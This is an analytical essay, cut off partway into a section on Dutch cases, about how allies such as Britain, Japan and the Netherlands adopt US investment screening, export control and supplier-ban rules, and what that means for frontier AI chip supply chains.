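# How Allied Middle Powers Adopt US Technology Security Rules, and What It Means for Governing Frontier AI

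## US technology security rules and how other states come to adopt them

Technology security rules are laws a government uses to try to keep rivals away from sensitive technology and out of the systems the country depends on. They govern who may buy domestic companies, which goods may be exported and to whom, and whose equipment may be used in phone networks. The United States has had such rules for decades. In August 2018 Congress rewrote much of the system in a single statute, mainly with China in mind, and successive administrations have since pressed allied governments to adopt similar rules.

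Many of those allies, such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, are middle powers, meaning they have advanced technology or large markets but do not lead in frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models). Their choices matter for AI because frontier models run on advanced chips, and no single government controls the supply chain for those chips. Dutch and Japanese firms build machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Allied states could set terms for that supply chain if they kept to common rules, but not if they had similar-looking national laws that diverged under pressure.

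### Three families of rule

In *Controlling critical technology in an age of geoeconomics*, Fägersten, Lovcalic and colleagues (2023) distinguish between the two oldest types of rule. Investment screening stops outsiders from acquiring know-how through investment, while export controls stop insiders from sending it abroad. Supplier bans, the newest of the three in this form, restrict what comes into the country.

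The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, screens foreign investment in the US. President Ford set it up in 1975 to study such investment. It became a serious obstacle only after Congress, alarmed by the Japanese firm Fujitsu's attempt to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, gave the president power to block foreign takeovers in 1988. Japan now runs its own screening system. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush used the power to make a Chinese state aerospace company give up MAMCO, a Seattle manufacturer. CFIUS now has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate it, after which the president normally has 15 days to decide. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018 extended the committee's reviews beyond takeovers to smaller transactions, such as minority stakes that give an investor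 access to a technology firm's private information. It also encouraged CFIUS to work with allied governments on screening.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers most US export controls. It keeps one list of goods, sorted by technical code, and another of foreign organisations, called the Entity List. Companies need a licence to sell to an organisation on the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses it. After BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, for example, American chip firms needed a licence even for orders Huawei had already placed.

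A supplier ban is cruder because no official has to weigh the risk of a particular purchase. Section 889 of the defence bill that President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 forbids federal agencies to buy telecoms equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE. The same bill also contained FIRRMA and the export control act from which BIS now draws its main powers.

### How the foreign direct product rule applies to a machine built abroad

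Most countries control what leaves their own territory, but the United States also claims control over some goods that never entered the country. The older basis for this claim is American content. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made product generally comes under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. A manufacturer can avoid this rule by buying parts elsewhere.

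The foreign direct product rule closes off that escape because it depends on the technology behind a product as well as the parts inside it. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the current Entity List version of the rule, which BIS wrote with Huawei in mind, to August 2020. In February 2022, BIS gathered the different versions into one section of its regulations (Federal Register, 2022). It added two more in October 2022 along with its controls on advanced chips, and another for chipmaking machines in December 2024. By April 2026 the section had eleven paragraphs of such rules, including one for AI model weights.

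The version covering machines matters most to Dutch and Japanese industry. Suppose a chip factory in China orders an etching machine built by a firm in the Netherlands or Japan. The firm's lawyers would work through four steps.

1. They check the machine's type. The rule covers a short set of codes for advanced chipmaking equipment. If the machine has a different code, this version does not apply, though another might.
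2. They look at how the machine came to be made. Any one of three links to American technology is enough. The machine may be the direct product of certain US-controlled software or technical know-how. It may come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of American technology. Or it may contain a component that came from such a plant.
3. They ask where the machine is going. The rule applies if the seller knows that the destination is Macau or a country in what BIS calls Group D:5, which includes China.
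4. If all three conditions hold, the machine is "subject to" US export regulations. That establishes jurisdiction and nothing more. Whether the sale needs an American licence is a separate question, with its own exemptions.

The last link of step two gives the rule most of its reach. A single chip inside the machine satisfies it if the plant that made the chip relied on equipment derived from listed American technology. "Production" of a chip includes packaging and testing, so a chip that a foreign company designed and etched abroad can still supply the link if American-derived testing equipment was essential to finishing it. Chipmaking machines are full of electronics, and very few chip plants do without American tools, so an advanced machine that fell outside the rule would be hard to build anywhere. BIS intended this, writing in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) that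 it wanted to cover equipment with essential components that nobody could produce without American technology.

At step four, the rule stops applying to many allies. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries that are exempt from some of these licence requirements, including Japan, the Netherlands and Britain but not South Korea or Taiwan. A Dutch etching machine and a Korean one with identical specifications can therefore both fall under American jurisdiction while only the Korean one needs an American licence.

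A neighbouring provision is more explicit about what the United States wants in return. For one class of lithography machine, the equipment that prints circuit patterns on silicon, BIS has removed the minimum content threshold when the machine will be used to make the most advanced chips. Any amount of controlled American content then brings the machine under US jurisdiction. The threshold applies again if the exporting country has put that machine on its own control list. Allied governments therefore have to choose between controlling the machine themselves and having the United States control it.

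Such a rule works only for a country in an unusual position, and the usual account of that position is *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019). The paper argues that global networks of finance and information grow unevenly. New members connect to whoever already has the most connections, so traffic ends up passing through a few hubs, mostly in rich countries and above all in the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions capable of giving the order, can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Where several states share the hubs, they may have to act together. SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, has its headquarters near Brussels, so Farrell and Newman expected the United States and its allies to be able to cut a country off from it only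 "so long as they agree". Chipmaking looks much more like SWIFT than like a purely American hub, because the United States shares control of the machinery with Dutch and Japanese firms. The product rule is an attempt to get the benefits of sole control anyway. Farrell and Newman tested their theory on payments and the internet, and mention supply chains only as a place where something similar seems to be happening. They also think networks are hard to change in the short and medium term but not permanently, and China is spending heavily to build a chip industry that does not depend on foreign suppliers.

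### The American rules and their nearest allied counterparts

| Date | US rule | Nearest allied counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | FIRRMA widens CFIUS screening | Japan: revised Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, in force 2020. Britain: National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force January 2022 |
| August 2018 | Section 889 ends federal purchases of Huawei and ZTE equipment | Britain: July 2020 decision to remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027 |
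| August 2020 | Present Entity List version of the product rule, aimed at Huawei | No equivalent |
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Japan: tool controls, July 2023. Netherlands: tool controls, September 2023 |
| December 2024 | Product rule for chipmaking machines | No equivalent; 33 countries exempt from certain licence requirements |
| January 2025 | Outbound investment rules, which limit Americans' own investments in sensitive Chinese technology | EU: screening under discussion since 2024 |
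| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, extending Entity List limits to firms that listed parties own by half or more | None before BIS suspended the rule that November |

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put the first of the chip controls into effect on 7 October 2022, so Japan followed about nine months later and the Netherlands about eleven. In every row where an ally has a counterpart, the American rule came first, but the dates alone cannot show that the allies copied it.

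### Four ways a policy spreads

Political scientists call the spread of policies between countries policy diffusion, and much of the later work on it starts from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006). They wanted to know why so many countries privatised state companies, opened up to foreign capital and became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s. They define diffusion as occurring when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries", and propose four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Gilardi's chapter *Transnational diffusion* uses the same four and reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence between states.

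Coercion means that a powerful state changes a weaker state's incentives until it adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. Loans with conditions are the standard example. Another form is what Simmons and colleagues, borrowing the term, call "go-it-alone power", in which a large state acts alone and leaves others little choice but to follow. The product rule fits this description well, because BIS needed nobody's consent to claim jurisdiction over Dutch machines. Once it had done so, the Dutch government could no longer leave them uncontrolled. To establish coercion, a researcher has to name the coercer, show that it wanted this particular policy and trace the channel through which it applied pressure. The states most dependent on the coercer should also be the most likely to adopt the policy. Even then, the government under pressure may have welcomed it. According to one account that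 Simmons and colleagues cite, some governments take International Monetary Fund loans because they want someone else to impose the conditions. Similarly, a ministry that already favours an export control may welcome US pressure because it can blame Washington when its own exporters object.

Competition spreads policies between equals when one country's policy wins investment or export orders and its rivals adopt it for fear of losing business. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties once their closest competitors had signed. For most security rules, competition should instead slow adoption, because an export control loses orders. It also rewards the country that holds out and sells what others have forbidden their own firms to sell, a practice known as backfilling. Competition does help to explain why the United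 States presses other states to adopt its controls. Exporters who have lost a market lobby for an "equal playing field", and an American toolmaker shut out of a Chinese factory has good reason to want its Dutch and Japanese competitors shut out too.

Governments learn from another country when its experience changes what they believe. If a policy visibly works in one place, other governments should become more likely to adopt it, though the lesson they draw may be wrong. Lee and Strang studied cuts to public employment in rich countries and found that governments readily accepted evidence that cuts helped the economy and tended to discount evidence that they did not. Security policy has few visible successes to learn from. CFIUS does not disclose which deals it is reviewing, and it relies on classified intelligence. An ally can still learn from the United States that a danger exists, or learn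 techniques such as which transactions should need advance notice, without any evidence that the American rule worked.

Governments can also emulate a policy without evidence that it works. They adopt it because their peers have, or because it has become part of what a responsible state is supposed to do. The telltale sign of emulation is that a government adopts a policy but does little to carry it out. Strang and Chang found that many countries ratified international treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The equivalent in technology security would be an investment screening law administered by a small office that receives few notifications and blocks no deals.

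### Similar laws and a shared threat

Simmons and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that governments decide independently, and this must be rejected before a policy's spread can be called diffusion. That is hard to do for technology security because the allies have been reacting to many of the same pressures. Fägersten and colleagues list some of them: China's drive since 2015 to dominate critical technologies, forced technology transfer and corporate espionage, pandemic shortages, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, where one company supplied 90% of those used by the major American technology firms. Governments facing these pressures could write similar laws within a few years of each other without being influenced by American law.

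US partners have not simply followed Washington's lead on economic security. *Economic security policies compared*, Edmonstone's September 2024 fact sheet on the United States and five of its partners, calls Japan an early mover and finds no American counterpart to its general economic security law, the Economic Security Promotion Act. South Korea's concern for its supply chains grew partly out of its own experience of economic coercion.

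Most cases have more detailed evidence than dates. Two governments can decide independently to control lithography machines, but if both set the threshold at the same obscure measurement, they have almost certainly been in contact. The shared threshold does not show whether one persuaded or pressured the other. Records of threats and exemptions help answer that question, and the lithography provision described above is a published example of an offered exemption. If an ally's law covers things the American rule leaves out, domestic motives probably played a part. The strongest evidence is whether an ally keeps its rule after US pressure ends. If it does, it had reasons of its own, whatever first prompted the rule.

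### Coverage, timing, enforcement and durability

Four tests assess whether allied rules work together, which is a separate question from why each government adopted them. A group of states can easily pass one test and fail another.

Coverage concerns whether allied rules apply to the same goods, buyers and deals. The rules can be worded differently as long as a buyer refused in one country cannot get an equivalent product in another. In a patchwork, unlike in a coherent coalition, a Chinese factory that cannot buy an American etching machine can still order a comparable one from Japan or get an engineer sent out to keep an old one running. Edmonstone's comparison showed gaps of this kind in 2024. Japan and Britain controlled their own advanced technology exports, the Netherlands controlled chipmaking equipment while the EU was still discussing coordination, and the entry for South Korea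 was blank.

Timing is the interval between the American rule and the allied one. Members of a coalition would act on the same date, or close enough to it that buyers could not exploit the gap. Gaps of nine or eleven months, like those after October 2022, give a factory time to stockpile.

Enforcement is the hardest of the four to judge from outside, since most licensing decisions are confidential. The available evidence is refused licences, blocked or unwound purchases, fines, and the number of officials doing the work. Two countries may have identical control lists, but if one approves nearly every application, they are not a coalition in practice, because exporters can choose to ship from the more lenient one.

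A rule is durable if it survives a change in the circumstances that produced it, such as a new government, Chinese retaliation, a national champion losing money, or a reversal in Washington. The United States wavered on its own Affiliates Rule, although allies tend to get the blame for this. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) recounts that BIS issued the rule on 29 September 2025, extending export restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed parties. On 10 November, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. An ally that had matched the rule in October 2025 would have been enforcing it alone within weeks.

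No coalition would score perfectly on all four. Members of a working coalition would treat a gap as a fault and have some procedure for closing it, whereas in a patchwork each gap gives someone a commercial advantage and stays open. The mechanism by which an ally adopted a rule gives some idea of how the rule might fail. A rule adopted under pressure should weaken when the pressure does, while one that answers a threat the ally sees for itself is more likely to survive a change of policy in Washington. Emulated rules are most likely to fail on enforcement. Competition gradually weakens all of these rules, because some company loses orders for as long as a control holds.

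## Investment screening in Britain and Japan

Investment screening has spread further among American allies than any other technology security rule, and the United States has openly promoted it. FIRRMA, the 2018 law that widened CFIUS's powers, called on the president to "urge and help allies and partners" to build similar processes. The Treasury has since supported more than 30 countries in proposing, revising or passing screening laws, according to *Harmonizing Inbound Investment Screening*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. CFIUS recorded 300 engagements with foreign counterparts in 2023. At the time of the review, 22 of the EU's 27 members had a screening law and the other five had started work on one.

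Britain wrote its investment screening law almost from scratch, while Japan has kept tightening a statute that dates from 1949.

### The reward for allies that screen

Congress paired the outreach with an incentive by allowing CFIUS, under FIRRMA, to relax some of its rules for investors from "excepted foreign states". According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *CFIUS Five Eyes Exceptions Complete*, these investors are exempt from mandatory filings and from CFIUS jurisdiction over certain property purchases and certain non-controlling stakes. CFIUS can still review their full takeovers.

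To qualify, a country must satisfy CFIUS that it "has established and is effectively utilizing a robust process" for screening investments and that it coordinates with the United States, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026). CFIUS can also revoke the privilege. The property version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determinations*, lets the committee rescind its finding whenever it thinks that appropriate.

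CFIUS named Australia, Canada and Britain as excepted states in February 2020, when Britain had no dedicated screening law. To stay on the list after 12 February 2022, each country needed a formal finding about its screening process. Parliament passed the National Security and Investment Act in April 2021, the Act took effect in January 2022, and CFIUS later made the finding for Britain. The only other country now on the list is New Zealand. All four belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with the United States. Japan is not on the list, although its screening law is older than Britain's and covers much smaller purchases, so a strict law alone does not seem to be enough to get a country listed.

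More recently, Treasury officials and the US Trade Representative secured investment security commitments in trade agreements with certain countries for the first time, according to CFIUS's annual report for 2025. This is closer to coercion than the earlier offers of technical help, because a country negotiating over tariffs has a lot to lose by refusing. The Treasury also began a pilot "fast track" scheme, under which it collects information from investors before they have a deal to file. Known investors from allied countries could then get quicker treatment without their governments having to earn excepted status.

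### What studies of the spread have found

The most detailed account is *If You Can't Beat Them, Join Them*, by the political scientists Bauerle Danzman and Meunier. Their dataset, PRISM, codes the screening laws of all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 2007 to 2021. It records which sectors each law covers, how large a stake triggers a review, how the law treats foreign governments as buyers, and how officials monitor and enforce it. Over that period, the number of screening mechanisms almost doubled and the average number of sectors under review more than doubled. Thresholds fell, so governments reviewed smaller stakes. Nearly all the new mechanisms were based on national security, whereas under many older ones governments had considered whether a purchase would benefit the economy.

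Bauerle Danzman and Meunier offer three explanations, which they regard as complementary. One is China's rise as an investor from the late 2000s until 2016. They point out that each expansion of CFIUS followed the arrival of an unfamiliar buyer: oil exporters in the 1970s, Japan in the 1980s, Gulf sovereign wealth funds after 2001, then China. Another is technological change. When car dashboards and dating apps collect sensitive data, it becomes hard to tell which companies are irrelevant to security.

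Their remaining explanation is diffusion, in which screening in some countries leads others to adopt it. If a country's neighbours all screen foreign investment and it does not, some of the money it attracts will be money they have refused, and the added risk probably outweighs the gain from extra investment. Neighbours' laws also provide templates and make retaliation by other governments less likely. Direct pressure came from American diplomacy, the promise of excepted status and, within Europe, the EU's 2019 screening framework, which set reporting duties and suggested sectors to cover.

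The trend in PRISM coincided with China's rise, FIRRMA and the pandemic, so it cannot show how much each of them mattered. Bauerle Danzman and Meunier found that EU members bordering Russia were significantly more likely than other members to create a screening mechanism early. American lobbying reached both groups, so the difference suggests that governments moved faster when they saw a threat of their own. Slovakia, for example, rushed its law through in 2021 because it feared that Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank, would end up with its main electricity producer. The statistical result concerns only timing within Europe, however, and is weak evidence about a country like Japan. The claim that excepted status moved governments rests on the wording of the law and the diplomacy around it, not on any measured effect.

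### Britain's National Security and Investment Act

Britain was already working on its law when senators introduced FIRRMA. The government had published a consultation paper on tighter control of foreign takeovers a few weeks earlier, in October 2017, and it published a full proposal in July 2018, shortly before President Trump signed FIRRMA. Excepted status may have sped up the British bill, but it cannot be the reason ministers wanted one.

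Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who acquires more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors must notify the government and wait for approval. The sectors include artificial intelligence, defence, data infrastructure and advanced materials, a category that for now covers most of the chip industry. Officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment. The minister then either lets the deal proceed or makes a final order, which can impose conditions, block the purchase or unwind it. A deal that closes without the required approval is legally void, and those responsible face up to five years in prison and fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. Ministers can also call in deals that did not require notification, for up to five years after completion.

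Most filings under the Act are mandatory, whereas most filings to CFIUS in the United States are voluntary, and Britain's caseload is much larger as a result. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) reports 347 CFIUS filings in 2025, in an economy many times the size. The Act covers buyers of any nationality, including British ones, while CFIUS reviews only foreign buyers. A single minister decides British cases, but in the United States a committee of nine agencies and offices reviews a deal and only the president can prohibit it. Britain is also less secretive than CFIUS, because ministers must publish a notice of every final order.

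The British system clears nearly all the deals notified to it. Officials cleared 95.6% of the 1,220 notifications they reviewed in 2025-26 without further action, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). They called in 54, plus six deals that they found through market monitoring and that had never been notified, according to Bristows' *NSIA report no 5*. Ministers then made nine final orders, one of which blocked a deal, compared with 17 orders the year before.

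Chinese buyers face much heavier scrutiny. They accounted for 2% of accepted notifications, but for 30% of call-ins and three of the nine orders, according to Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*. British buyers featured in five orders and American buyers in two, though these counts overlap because one deal can have several buyers. The government found 42 possible cases of buyers completing a notifiable deal without approval. In each, it accepted an assurance that the buyer had taken steps to prevent a repeat, rather than imposing a penalty. Mitchell and colleagues wonder how long it will be before the government penalises a buyer to deter others.

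#### Redefining the AI sector

Since 2022 the AI category has covered companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. The UK government proposed a different approach in July 2025 and published its decision in March 2026 as the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). The category will focus on firms that create or modify AI systems. Firms that only use AI will mostly drop out, including those that run licensed third-party systems or make minor modifications during routine deployment.

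For frontier AI, the government's more interesting proposal is to cover the development of systems that create or improve AI capabilities or speed up computation. A company building general-purpose models could argue that it falls outside the present three purposes, but it would have trouble making that argument about the proposed addition. Some respondents asked for a threshold based on computing power, which would have identified frontier developers more clearly, but the government's list of revisions does not include one. Others wanted the rules on AI testing limited to sensitive work such as safety and security testing of frontier models, and the government agreed to reconsider which kinds of testing bear directly on national security. It also plans a separate, deliberately broad semiconductor category and wants to bring all third-party data centres into scope.

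None of these changes has taken effect. The old definitions stay in force until Parliament receives new regulations. In late September 2026, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the defence think tank RUSI, still described the changes as awaiting legislation.

#### The Newport Wafer Fab order

Newport Wafer Fab, in south Wales, was Britain's largest chip factory. In July 2021 Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, raised its stake in the plant from 14% to 100%. Parliament had passed the new Act, but it was not yet in force. The Act still covered the deal because its drafters, expecting buyers to rush to close deals before it took effect, had given ministers power over any purchase completed since 12 November 2020.

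The business secretary called the deal in during May 2022. That November the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, which took it back to its original holding or less. The published order gave two reasons. Nexperia might bring work on compound semiconductors back to the site, and the know-how could then leak abroad. And the site's links with the cluster of chip firms around it might keep that cluster out of future national security projects. In March 2024 the American firm Vishay completed its purchase of the factory for $177 million. (Nexperia's troubles with its own government, in The Hague, came later.)

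The case shows that ministers can use the Act to unwind a deal sixteen months after it closed, even when the buyer is registered in an allied country. It is also unusual. RUSI counts five outright prohibitions in the Act's first full reporting year, none in the second, and one in each of the next two. In the most recent, ministers stopped a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from Versarien, a British graphene company. More often they attach conditions, and not only to Chinese buyers. When the American firm Quantum Design bought Oxford Nanoscience in 2025, it had to keep manufacturing and supplying from Britain. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Truflo Marine Limited* (2026), published in October, is another order on an American buyer.

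Britain has never given American investors privileges like those British investors get in the United States through excepted status. A parliamentary committee called for a fast track for "allied" capital, but the government rejected the idea, according to Paul Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*.

### Japan before 2026

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act began in 1949 as a near-total ban on dealings with foreigners, which governments loosened in stages from the 1980s. A foreign investor must notify the government before buying into a company in a designated sector, such as weapons, nuclear power or chipmaking equipment. The 2019 reform, in force since 8 May 2020, cut the threshold for listed companies from 10% of the shares to 1%, though many investors can claim an exemption. Buying even one share of an unlisted company requires notice.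 Britain's threshold is 25%.

Filings under Japan's inward investment screening system rose from 594 in fiscal 2018 to 3,401 in fiscal 2025, according to *対内直接投資審査制度の高度化について*, an article on upgrading the system by four Finance Ministry officials (Haruki, Kashiwagi and colleagues, 2026). The biggest jump, to 1,946, came in fiscal 2019, before the 1% threshold applied. The officials attribute the growth mainly to newly designated sectors and to a requirement that investors give notice of certain acts as shareholders, such as voting for a new director.

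Formal interventions remained very rare. Haruki and colleagues list two. In 2008 the government stopped a foreign fund from raising its stake in an electricity company, and in April 2026 it recommended that the private equity firm MBK Partners halt its purchase of Makino Milling Machine, a machine-tool maker. Kang and Belosludova (2026), in *Japan Passes FEFTA Amendments Expanding FDI Screening*, contrast the Makino case with MBK's bid for Altemira, a maker of aluminium products, which the government cleared a month later. The buyer was the same, so the difference must lie largely in what the targets make and whom they supply.

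Japan's screening is more than mere emulation, even though it has produced only two interventions in eighteen years. In *Coordinating investment screening across the US, Japan, and Korea trilateral* (Yeo and Bauerle Danzman, 2024), Bauerle Danzman says that officials quietly tell the investor what would have to change, and the investor either changes it or gives up. She still judges CFIUS much more assertive. *New FDI Regulations in Japan and Interagency Oversight Akin to US CFIUS* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) goes further, reporting that the government often asks for a signed promise to respect various restrictions and won't approve the investment without it, although no statute provided for such promises. Nobody publishes these exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell whether Japan is lenient or is strict in private.

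### The amendment of May 2026

On 29 May 2026 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the largest revision of the country's investment screening system since 2019. Most of the revision must take effect by 5 June 2027, and cabinet orders will settle many of the details. The revision makes four main changes.

**Indirect acquisitions.** Until now the law has covered only direct purchases of shares in Japanese companies by foreigners. Morgan Lewis gives the example of a Chinese investor buying a Singapore company that owns part of a Japanese chipmaker, a deal over which Japan had no say. Under the amendment, an investor may have to notify the government if it takes 50% or more of the votes in the intermediate company, or if its associates become a majority of the directors. The duty also depends on who the investor is and how much of the Japanese firm the intermediate company holds. For a high-risk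 investor, such as a foreign government, the ministry plans to require notification when that holding is as little as 1% of a listed firm. For ordinary investors the threshold is 50%. If an order against the new owner would not work, the government can tell the intermediate company to sell its Japanese shares.

**Mitigation measures** are promises an investor makes so that a worrying deal can go ahead, such as not to look at the company's confidential information or not to use its votes as a foreign government wishes. The amendment gives these promises a legal footing. An investor must include them in its notification and notify again before dropping or changing one, and the government can then forbid the change. According to Kang and Belosludova, an investor who agreed to new promises partway through a review used to withdraw the filing and start again, but will now be able to amend it.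 If fewer than 14 days of the waiting period are left when the government accepts the amended filing, the period is extended until 14 days after the acceptance.

**Intervention after closing.** Japan's government could previously require a report on a foreign investment in a company outside the designated sectors, but could not act on it. This was a large gap, since about half of Japan's roughly 4,000 listed firms classify themselves as outside the critical sectors, according to Yamazaki's Reuters report, *Japan seeks power to order divestment of foreign acquisitions*. For five years after such a deal, the government will now be able to demand information from a high-risk investor that took 10% or more and, if necessary, order it to sell. Haruki and colleagues illustrate why this might matter with masks and medical gowns, which almost nobody considered strategic before the pandemic.

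A Japanese resident or company that invests under the control of a foreign government and for its benefit will count as a foreign investor.

The ministry also plans to drop some filings it considers unnecessary. It will narrow the information technology sectors covered, which generate much of the caseload, and stop requiring notice when a shareholder votes to reappoint the same director. But it also plans to require notification from buyers of companies in any sector that hold particular technologies, and expects to take the list of technologies from Japan's export control rules.

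### Is it a Japanese CFIUS?

On 29 June 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, opened the first meeting of the Japan Foreign Investment Committee (JFIC), which some English-language accounts call a Commission. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the Ministry of Finance's official record, *対日外国投資委員会 議事録* (2026). The Ministry of Finance and the National Security Secretariat chair the committee jointly, and the foreign, trade and defence ministries are its core members. Officials rather than ministers will do the routine work, because there are about 3,000 cases a year.

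When the bill passed, Jiji Press' *Japan OKs Bill to Establish Japan's Version of CFIUS* (2026) described the system as modelled on CFIUS. Kang and Belosludova partly disagree because the law does not create a standalone, centralised body like the American one. Asaoka, Shimada and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *"J-CFIUS" reforms are here*, and worry that consultation among ministries will slow approvals that used to involve only one ministry. But Morgan Lewis expects Japan's system to operate in substantially the same way as CFIUS.

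This dispute is partly about words, since CFIUS is not a standalone agency either, and JFIC closely resembles it as an interdepartmental committee. The important differences are in their powers. US law authorises CFIUS itself to review deals, impose conditions and refer a case to the president. Debevoise notes that in Japan formal authority stays with the finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry, who must consult other departments only when the two ministers judge it necessary. CFIUS can also review a foreign takeover of any American business, while Japan's power to review takeovers still depends on the sector and the kind of investor.

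Japan's reasons for borrowing seem to be mostly domestic. Takaichi told the committee's first meeting that she had pledged to create it in her campaign to lead her party, and that it then became part of the coalition agreement. She also complained that ministries worked in silos. The new power over completed deals has a clearer foreign source. Haruki and colleagues write that the ministry learned from the rules of the United States, Britain, Germany and Canada, all of which can review deals that nobody had to notify. Debevoise and Morgan Lewis both suggest that a stronger system might also help Japan win excepted status. That motive is plausible, but the lawyers inferred it, and Takaichi did not mention it.

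### Both countries against the four tests

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory filing | A minority of deals | Stakes above 25% in 17 sectors | From 1% of a listed firm, or any share of an unlisted one, in designated sectors, with exemptions |
| Who decides | CFIUS; only the president can prohibit | One minister | Finance minister and sector minister |
| Filings in the latest year | 347 | 1,324 | 3,401 |
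| Known interventions | Conditions on 12% of full notices in 2025; four presidential decisions in 2024-25 | Nine orders in 2025-26, one a block | Two: 2008 and 2026 |

The three systems' coverage now overlaps well for the deals that matter most here, such as a Chinese purchase of a chip designer or an AI developer. The gaps are in less central cases. Until its amendment takes effect, Japan cannot review the Singapore deal in Morgan Lewis's example, whereas CFIUS can review indirect purchases of control. CFIUS has no jurisdiction over factories that foreign companies build from scratch, and CSIS mentions one such project that CFIUS could not block despite a clear security concern.

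Japan's main reform took effect 21 months after FIRRMA, and Britain's Act 41 months after. Delay matters less for screening than for export controls because buyers cannot stockpile companies, but they can rush a purchase through before screening begins, as the Newport deal showed. Britain addressed this by applying its Act to deals completed before it took effect. Japan's new power over completed deals will partly address the same problem.

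Britain passes the enforcement test, with the reservation that its penalties are unused. At the 12% rate that Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports, the United States imposed conditions on about 25 of the deals notified in 2025, compared with eight in Britain's last year. Japan is harder to judge. Its screening team had just over 60 members in early 2026, by Yamazaki's account, for more than 3,000 filings a year, and the trade ministry handles about nine-tenths of the reviews. Takayama (2026), an economist at a Japanese research institute, argued in *日本版 CFIUS成否のカギは実効性を支える機能とキャパシティの確保* before the law passed that its success would depend on functions and capacity. Most of the government's recommendations will also stay private, because under a June 2026 policy it publishes orders but confirms a recommendation only when the investor has disclosed it.

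Cooperation on individual cases is limited. FIRRMA allows American officials to share some information about particular deals with allies, but Bauerle Danzman believes they do so sparingly. Some newer arrangements do not involve the United States. Japan's foreign minister told the JFIC meeting that joint declarations with Britain and Australia commit the countries to share more information on investment screening.

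The British rule has lasted through the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024 and the Treasury's courting of Chinese investment. Officials called in between 4.4% and 4.5% of notifications in each of three consecutive years. Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, and RUSI expects Britain to change what it wants to control, with dependence on American technology now among the worries. Japan's system has come under strain from the United States. In January 2025 President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on national security grounds. Bauerle Danzman had already found it hard to see a risk that would justify blocking the deal rather than attaching conditions. President Trump allowed it with conditions that June. Excepted status would not have helped Nippon Steel, because it does not cover takeovers. Japan still tightened its own law the following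 year, while raising its target for foreign investment by 20%.

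## Two Dutch interventions: Nexperia and Solvinity

In September 2025 the Dutch government froze the affairs of Nexperia, the Chinese-owned chipmaker that Britain had earlier forced to sell its Newport factory. Eight months later it blocked an American company from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that hosts the national login system. The government did not use its general investment screening law in either case, since that law came too late for Nexperia and the government used a narrower telecoms law for Solvinity. Both disputes went to court, so outsiders can see more of the reasoning than they usually can with CFIUS or the Japanese ministries.

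### Three Dutch laws

The general law is the Wet Vifo (short for the Dutch for investments, mergers and acquisitions), in force since June 2023. It requires buyers of any nationality, including Dutch ones, to notify the government before taking control of a company that provides vital services (such as Schiphol airport), manages a high-tech business campus, or has sensitive technology. A decree lists the technologies, starting from the EU's control lists of military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). It marks a few as highly sensitive, including semiconductors, quantum technology and photonics. Buyers of companies with these technologies must notify the government if the deal would give them at least 10% of the votes. By 2025 the government had proposed adding artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Ministers can also examine deals completed since 8 September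 2020.

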